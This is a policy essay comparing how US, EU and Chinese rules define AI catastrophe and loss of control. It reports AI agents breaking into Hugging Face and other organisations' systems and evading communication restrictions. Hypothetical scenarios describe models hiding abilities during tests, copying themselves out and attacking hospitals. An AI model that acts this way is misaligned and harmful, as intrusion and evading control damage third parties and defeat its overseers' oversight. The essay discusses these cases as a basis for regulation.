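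All this work treats AI mainly as something that people attack, defend or use. The exception, from October 2026, is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's main cybersecurity agency. It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and in doing so break their operator's limits or undermine human oversight. An action does not count if a hostile outsider tricked the agent into it, but an incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company.

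The Hugging Face break-in appears to fit this definition, because OpenAI did not direct its agents to break into another company. LeCun maintains that the agents were only doing what people had asked, but the definition depends on whether the operator directed the particular action.

NIST's guidance thus again covered AI systems that act against their operators' wishes, 27 months after misalignment was dropped from the profile and three months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Someone who favours the evidence rule could say that it worked, since the evidence came from an incident that killed nobody and officials responded within months. Officials had begun work even before the disclosure. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting that May, prompted by the Action Plan, where more than 400 people considered harm from AI's unintended actions as well as from misuse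 and attacks.

This is a fair defence, but it depends on the first serious incident having been small, which was partly luck. The October guidance is also voluntary, and the three agencies have left a system for scoring the severity of control incidents to future work. Until they produce one, "control incident" covers both an agent that makes an unauthorised payment and one that shuts down a power grid.

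## The European Union and China: loss of control as a listed risk

The European Union listed loss of control as a risk in July 2025, when NIST was still excluding such risks as speculative. This was a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee made preventing loss of control a principle of the country's guidance on AI safety. The EU can fine a company that neglects the risk, while the Chinese guidance carries no penalty. However, Chinese regulators have more power than European ones to keep a chatbot off the market.

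### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest cover models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the model. The definition does not mention human extinction, though harm on that scale would meet its requirement of a significant impact.

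Legislators needed a simpler way to decide which models to cover, so they chose computing power. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the strictest category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (or weight) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would therefore take about

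6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is more than three times the threshold. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model that falls below the threshold.

The definition changes as the most advanced models improve, but the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. As computing gets cheaper, a growing number of ordinary models will cross it. The experts who drafted the EU's detailed safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, which reproduces those rules, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or consider thresholds based on a model's capabilities.

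### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not explain how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how they can do so. The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. Every company that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks.

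| Risk | What the company has to consider |
|---|---|
| CBRN | whether the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or worse |
| Loss of control | whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | whether it enables large, sophisticated attacks, for example on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | whether it could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

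Under this definition, a model that nobody can shut down would count as a loss of control even if it had harmed no one. But the definition concerns control of a particular model, so it doesn't fit a slow loss of human influence well. People might be able to switch off every AI system in a country but not dare to because hospitals would stop working. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate catastrophic risks for this kind of reason.

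Companies also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four. The drafters' examples include concentration of power, for which none of the four big developers' frameworks sets a specific threshold. A company must draw on these examples when it compiles its list, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

The drafters treat missing evidence in nearly the opposite way from NIST. They invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, and ask companies to extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption. This avoids waiting for a disaster, but companies have to decide how far to extrapolate. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also says that policymakers have no shared, usable idea of what "loss of control" means in practice. One company might test whether its model can copy itself while another tests whether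 its model resists shutdown, and officials would struggle to compare the results.

The concern reached the EU's rules mainly through international summits and scientists. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the Act had no such rules. Legislators added them in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In the Act's introductory recitals, they explained that international discussions had identified problems of control and alignment, and they also mentioned models that copy themselves. Independent experts then led the drafting of the Code, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, chaired one of their working groups.

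Developers' warnings probably helped make the subject respectable, but developers did not campaign for these rules. Sam Altman signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and the same month he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon took this back. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the underlying models, partly to protect European start-ups.

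### One model, step by step

Suppose Norda, an invented company that has signed the Code, has trained the model in the calculation above. It wants to sell the model as an agent that writes software and use it to help build its next model.

Norda first writes a safety framework like those frontier companies already publish. It gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Then it assesses the four risks. For loss of control, its staff write a scenario in which the model recognises tests, hides some of its abilities during them and later copies itself to a server outside the company.

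Norda tests the model on each stage of the scenario, and independent evaluators do too unless Norda qualifies for an exception. The tests cover both what the model can do and what it tends to do. In this case, the model completes half of the self-copying tasks when told to, and seldom attempts to copy itself otherwise.

Norda now has to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It could give figures, such as a 1–5% chance of €10 billion to €50 billion in damage. But the drafters also accept words instead of figures, such as "unlikely" for the probability and "high" for the severity.

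Norda must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers of ability, including at least one the model has not reached, and say what safeguards each tier requires. It puts a model in a higher tier if the model completes 60% of the self-copying tasks. Norda's model scored 50%, but Norda must leave a safety margin in case the test understated the model's ability. It adds 15 points, which brings the score to 65%, and treats the model as being in the higher tier.

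Norda therefore makes the agent ask a person before it connects to the internet, has a second system monitor its work, and stops it from changing the code that trains its successor. Norda then repeats the assessment with these safeguards in place. It has promised to stop developing, selling and using the model if the risk is still unacceptable.

By the day of release, Norda sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes what would make the justification fail. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant test, so that officials can judge for themselves. Norda does not need the AI Office's approval before it releases the model.

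A few months later, Norda learns that its agent has used a stolen password to break into another company's network. How quickly Norda has to report the break-in depends on the harm.

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
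| a death | 10 days |
| serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines run from the moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Norda has five days.

The weak point is that Norda wrote the tests and chose both the 60% and the 15 points. If it had put the higher tier at 70%, the same model would have stayed below it and needed fewer safeguards. Norda has to justify such choices, but mostly against vague standards such as "appropriate" and "acceptable". People who want a stricter Code object mainly to this vagueness, and companies that dislike the Code complain that they cannot tell what would satisfy the regulator. The standards are vague because a fixed test written in 2025 would probably be too easy for the models of 2026. As a result, the Code works only if officials have the skill and time to challenge a company's choices.

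### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign the Code, in the summer of 2025. Google signed despite its concern that the rules could slow European AI. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

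None of these public objections was mainly about loss of control. xAI accepted the part of the Code that covers it but rejected the rest, and Meta added loss of control to its own framework nine months after refusing to sign the Code.

Cost was a more common complaint. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone important parts of the Act for two years because they found the rules unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. The safety chapter, however, burdens few companies as long as few models pass the threshold, and small developers can send shorter reports. METR (2025) has also written a sample framework, covering the four risks, for an imaginary developer. The sample lowers costs for a newcomer, but a company that copies it may not have thought carefully about its own model.

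### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers' obligations began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model taken off the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

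The EU's simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law a few days earlier and did not change these powers. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it delays many of the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028. It also makes the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. ChatGPT is one such system.

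The office is small for such work. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit and praised the British institute for recruiting specialists with higher pay and its own head-hunters. The organisation Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

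The break-in at Hugging Face tested the system before the powers had begun. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learnt about the break-in from a company's blog post. OpenAI had signed the Code, which gives signatories five days to report serious cyber attacks involving their models. Benifei's remark suggests that no report reached the AI Office before the blog post did.

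The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that these concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model that had entered three other organisations' systems. The companies had volunteered documents, but officials judged them insufficient. Virkkunen said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

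*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission had not yet fined anyone over the incidents.

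Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment, and lawyers disagree. The Act exempts research, testing and development that happen before a model goes on the market, so if the escaped models were not yet on sale, a company could argue that the Act did not apply to them. Signatories of the Code have promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. It would be odd if regulators could act on a loss of control only after the company had started selling the model, because developers such as Anthropic expect the danger to appear first inside their own laboratories.

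Other critics think the Commission depends too much on what companies tell it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations, whose supporters include Stuart Russell. The organisations point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the means to check them, for example on how much computing a company has used. Officials cannot tell from outside whether a company used 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, or 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

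### China's framework

A Chinese committee that sets cybersecurity standards and the national team that responds to computer emergencies issued guidance called the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and version 2.0 a year later. The first version mentioned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from people, but listed this among the ethical risks of using AI. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles and linked such a loss to threats to humanity's survival and development. It calls for AI to remain under human control, with people able to intervene in an emergency.

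The writers also worry that models absorb basic knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons from their training data, and that extremists or terrorists could use it to design and make such weapons, a form of catastrophic misuse. They describe this as a loss of control over the knowledge, so the phrase has a wider meaning than in the EU's Code. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also find growing concern about the abuse of open-source models.

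That concern is awkward for China because many of its leading developers publish their models' weights, and a developer cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded it. Chinese releases also affect the European rules. Under the Code, a company does not have to protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption is sensible, since few people would steal a model when they could download a better one, but each powerful open release reduces the number of models that companies must protect.

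The framework is guidance, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European bodies, notes in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the framework makes technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life. Sheehan and Singer treat it as a roadmap for future standards, which is probably the best way to judge its importance. Companies must register public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, whose security assessment already draws on a TC260 standard. The assessment concentrates on illegal and politically unacceptable content, but the government could add a test for self-copying without creating a new procedure. The AI Office has no comparable power to make a company wait for permission.

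It is hard to tell whether China will use its power in this way. Chinese regulators do not appear to have published any case in which they delayed or withdrew a model because it might escape control, though they may have raised such problems with companies in private. Newspapers have reported the European Commission's questions to OpenAI, but outsiders have nothing similar from Beijing. The framework is therefore better evidence of what Chinese officials worry about than of what they do.

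Security bodies wrote the framework, but Chinese scientists had been making the same argument for years. Zeng Yi, now at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, signed the 2023 extinction statement. China Daily (2025) quotes Wang Yingchun of the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calling the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". In a commentary on the internet regulator's website, Wang wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The order of these aims may be revealing, since Chinese officials have long treated AI as a matter of political stability and more recently as an extinction risk.

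### Escaping human constraints

China's language became stronger on 3 November 2026, when its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. China still has no comprehensive AI law, although the government put one on its legislative agenda in 2023.

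In the same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

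Party members read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks, so the essay makes it safer for Chinese officials to take the subject seriously, but it does not require anyone to act. It is also about global governance, in which China wants a larger role. The best-known escapes so far have involved American models, so Beijing gives up little by warning about them. The planning agency's announcement will be more informative once there is a draft law, because Beijing would give up more by limiting Chinese developers.

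### What Chinese developers say

Chinese companies have said much less about extreme risk than American ones. Zhipu made the clearest commitment in May 2024, when it joined OpenAI, Google and others in signing the Seoul summit's promises. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below those thresholds. But none of the twelve company frameworks on METR's list is Chinese. The nearest equivalent is a framework that the Shanghai laboratory published in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. It covers loss of control and sets "red lines" for developers. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, also signed domestic safety commitments on matters such as testing and transparency.

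Individual Chinese executives have mostly talked about things other than loss of control. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described superintelligence as the industry's ultimate goal and expected AI to reach it by improving itself, a process Amodei fears. Two months later Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, warned about jobs in one of the gloomier public statements by a Chinese developer. Chen said AI might take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that technology companies should help to protect society.

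Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with government backing. One of its five groups of risks is "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", which covers mainly loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous abilities. Qiao and colleagues think the most pressing dangers now are crime, false information and failures in critical systems. They say people do not yet understand what could trigger an existential disaster, but unlike NIST they take this as a reason to assess the risk in advance. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend testing before deployment, thresholds that developers set beforehand, and a way to shut the system down.

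These are close to the EU's requirements, and some of the same people are involved. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who co-led the report, also chairs the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act. The report expressly does not represent the position of any contributor or institution, so it would be wrong to quote it as Huawei's or Baidu's view. But staff from both companies put their names to it, and it lists human survival among the things at stake.

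The companies may be silent because their leaders think the danger is remote, or regard it as a problem for whoever has the most powerful models. Another possible reason is that the government watches what prominent business people say, and until recently an executive who predicted the end of humanity would have gone further than the Party's own journal.

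## California, New York and Illinois: catastrophe defined in statute

American AI executives have warned that the technology could end humanity, but several of their companies fought a 2024 California bill that would have imposed legal duties based on such warnings. Congress has not regulated AI, so developers in the United States get their main legal definitions of an AI catastrophe from the states.

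### SB 1047 and its opponents

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm". ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* gives examples such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyber attack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill did not specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties".

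Developers would have had to test each model for its ability to cause critical harm before using or releasing it. According to Inside Global Tech, they would also have had to keep the results for as long as the model was available and five years afterward. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut a model down completely, though the final version limited this duty to copies they controlled, because developers cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

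If a developer broke these rules and somebody died or lost property as a result, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a later violation. If that computing cost $1 billion, the first penalty could reach $100 million.

Companies influenced the bill before they took their final positions. An earlier version would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government, according to a California Assembly analysis. In July 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener to focus on punishing companies after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety practices beforehand. Wiener dropped the new division and relaxed the legal standard to "reasonable care", which Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* calls the default in common law. The standard did not require developers to prove a model safe or prevent every harm. Fortune (2024) reported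 that Wiener called the result a "light-touch bill" and that the Assembly passed it 41 to 9.

| Company | What its leaders had said about the danger | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement | opposed |
| Google | Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it | opposed |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed it | asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
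| Meta | none of its leaders signed it | opposed |
| xAI | Musk did not sign it but had warned of "civilization destruction" | Musk supported it |

Meta and xAI acted largely in line with their leaders' public views. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should make the rules. Its call for federal rules was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for federal licences, but Congress was not close to passing such rules. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill, as did Hinton and Bengio.

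A person can fear extinction and still think a particular bill is bad, so a fairer test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports some other binding rule that has a chance of becoming law. Anthropic has done better on this test over time. In June 2026, Amodei proposed a system in which the government could block a dangerous model. That is stricter than the bill he had supported only cautiously two years earlier.

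Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

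Governor Newsom had a point about small models when he vetoed SB 1047, since a biological design tool can be dangerous without being large. But exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so size can't fully explain why he rejected one bill and signed the other. What the bills require probably mattered more, because SB 1047 would have prohibited some releases, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their plans and follow them.

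### SB 53's definition

After the veto, a group of experts advised Newsom on what to do instead. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that their emphasis on transparency encouraged Wiener to rebuild his proposal around it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the result, SB 53, as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation.

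Under the text in the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that meets four conditions:

1. A developer's building, storage, use or release of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
2. The harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
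3. The harm would come from a single incident.
4. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carry out a cyber attack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

California's legal definition of catastrophe includes loss of control. The risk must be "foreseeable", but a company that has warned investors about losing control of its models would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

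SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths, is low. On the British scale that the House of Lords committee used, 51 deaths would count as "moderate", and OpenAI's main framework sets its threshold in the thousands. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at more than 100, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators halved it but added exemptions for harm from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and for harm from the federal government's lawful activities. A fall in share prices does not count as damage to property.

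### Three disasters under the definition

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a long software task. The agent copies itself to other servers so that nobody can interrupt it, then breaks into a hospital network to get more computing power. Equipment fails in several hospitals that night and 60 patients die. This meets all four conditions, because the agent evaded control, carried out a cyber attack and killed more than 50 people in one incident. If only 40 patients had died, with no other serious injuries and little damage, the event would not have met the definition. The company would still have had to report it, because California separately requires companies to report any loss of control that causes death or injury.

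Suppose that a popular chatbot gives slightly wrong advice about heart medicines, and 5,000 people die over four years, one at a time and in different places. The toll is 100 times the threshold, but there is no single incident. A lawyer might argue that the chatbot's release was the incident, but the fourth condition doesn't list bad medical advice. For the same reasons, the definition leaves out people's gradual loss of jobs and influence.

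In the last case, a model escapes its developer's control and releases a pathogen that kills all eight billion people. This far exceeds the threshold and clearly fits the definition. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue to recover it, but nobody would be left to enforce or pay it.

Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, for making a false statement about its safety measures, or for breaking its own framework. A company that had met these requirements would owe no fine for the hospital deaths, although the patients' families could still sue it under ordinary law.

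A permanent AI takeover that killed nobody might not meet the statutory definition of catastrophe. The AI would have evaded control, but without 50 serious injuries, the case would depend on whether a court treated whatever the AI had seized as lost property. A dictator's seizure of power using an obedient AI would be further from the definition, because the AI would be under its user's control.

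### Publication, incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 can therefore prevent the worst outcomes only through what it makes companies do beforehand. Its main duties apply to frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that states its thresholds for catastrophic risk and its safeguards. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

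The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that they evade human oversight. The company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. California's law clearly covers internal models, while lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's AI Act does. But California's law covers fewer models overall. The model from Norda, the invented company, was trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well above the EU's computing threshold but below California's.

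Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to a later California Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, so loss of control now counts only if it causes death or injury. A loss of control that hurts nobody may be the most useful warning officials could get, but a company has to report it only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

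OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so SB 53 requires OpenAI to report the break-in only if the agents' conduct counts as deception. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes how the agents found ways to communicate with one another despite restrictions meant to prevent it. A lawyer could reasonably call this either deception or just disobedience. The EU's Code of Practice avoids the problem by requiring a report of any serious cybersecurity breach.

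SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They need "reasonable cause" to believe it exists, which is easier to show than the well-substantiated evidence in NIST's guidance. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and update the employee monthly on any investigation. But these protections cover only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Jacob Coxon would probably not have been protected, both because he worked on training models at Anthropic and because he published his warning on X. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees.

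The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. This seems right, since SB 53 does not require an independent audit, and Stelling and colleagues found that much of what companies promise is too vague for outsiders to check. The fines are also small. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU could demand 3%.

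No fine under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the law works, because California's public records law does not apply to the incident reports. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the reports that does not name the companies.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course to California's two bills. The legislature passed a strict version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53.

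| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | mass casualties or $500 million | over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | close to California's |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | yes | no | yes | no |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
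| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computing | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

In both states, legislators removed the ban on dangerous releases and sharply reduced the fines. Developers had been lobbying against stricter versions of the bills. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI investor Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it would campaign against Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

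The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for developers. Like California, New York applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Its clearest improvement on SB 53 is that developers must report incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days. Under the longer deadline, an escaped model could keep copying itself for two weeks before officials knew.

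Illinois has gone further in checking what companies do. Its law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors can find breaches that no employee reports, which partly answers the complaint about California. But if they check a company only against its own framework, they cannot make a weak framework stronger.

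Large developers operate nationwide, so they will probably have to meet the strictest of the three laws on each point. The cost should be modest because the laws are so similar, which weakens the industry's argument that it faces 50 incompatible sets of rules.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

The industry's allies have tried several times to get Congress to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

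In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked Congress for a single "minimally burdensome" national standard. It argued that states should not regulate AI development, because development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. It also wanted to stop states from penalising developers when others use their models to break the law. Mondaq's *What's Next for AI Regulation and Litigation* describes another attempt to override the states, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives that June.

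The argument about borders is reasonable in principle, since a pathogen released in Nevada would not stop at the California border. A federal law with similar duties and real inspections would be better than three state laws. But the White House also asked Congress not to create a new body to regulate AI, so its plan would remove the state rules on catastrophic risk and put little in their place. California's SB 53 already allows for a better arrangement, in which the Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

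Congress had not overridden the state laws by early December 2026, and the Democrats who won control of it in November want more regulation (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

States have meanwhile used older laws against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users, and the state's Attorney General calls ChatGPT "a dangerous public nuisance". In September, Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The judge had not ruled on the request by mid-November. Eight other states sued in October, asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can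 ensure the AI is aligned with human values.

### A lawsuit built on the executives' warnings

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to go much further and stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing any system more capable than their best ones on that date. They also want the court to prohibit AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable AI on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

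The non-profits are using California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop unlawful or unfair business practices. The law is broad because it borrows from others: if a company breaks some other law in the course of business, a judge can treat that as unfair competition and forbid it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the non-profits call unlawful:

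- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing human-level AI or superintelligence
- releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to health or property that affects a whole community. A traditional example is a factory whose fumes poison a town.

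The non-profits draw much of their evidence from the defendants' own statements and say that, unfortunately, the defendants "are not wrong". Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Amodei's 25% estimate and the warning in Anthropic's prospectus that insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

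These quotations make it hard for the companies to deny knowing about the danger, but they are much weaker evidence of how large it is. The non-profits claim that the companies put "intolerably high odds" on extreme devastation, including the death of every human being. Amodei's figure covers outcomes far short of that, and Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed. If judges treat such remarks as grounds for a ban, executives will have a strong reason to stop making them, which would leave the public less informed.

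The incidents in the complaint are probably better evidence, because they have already happened and courts have experience with trespass and property damage. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the non-profits cite AI agents that entered an Australian government health database, tried to hack a university's digital library and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But these incidents mostly support a narrower order, such as a ban on running agents without proper isolation. They don't by themselves justify a freeze on all more capable models.

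To sue under the Unfair Competition Law as private plaintiffs, the non-profits must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. They argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. This could succeed, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. However, the companies may reply that warning about AI was already part of the non-profits' work.

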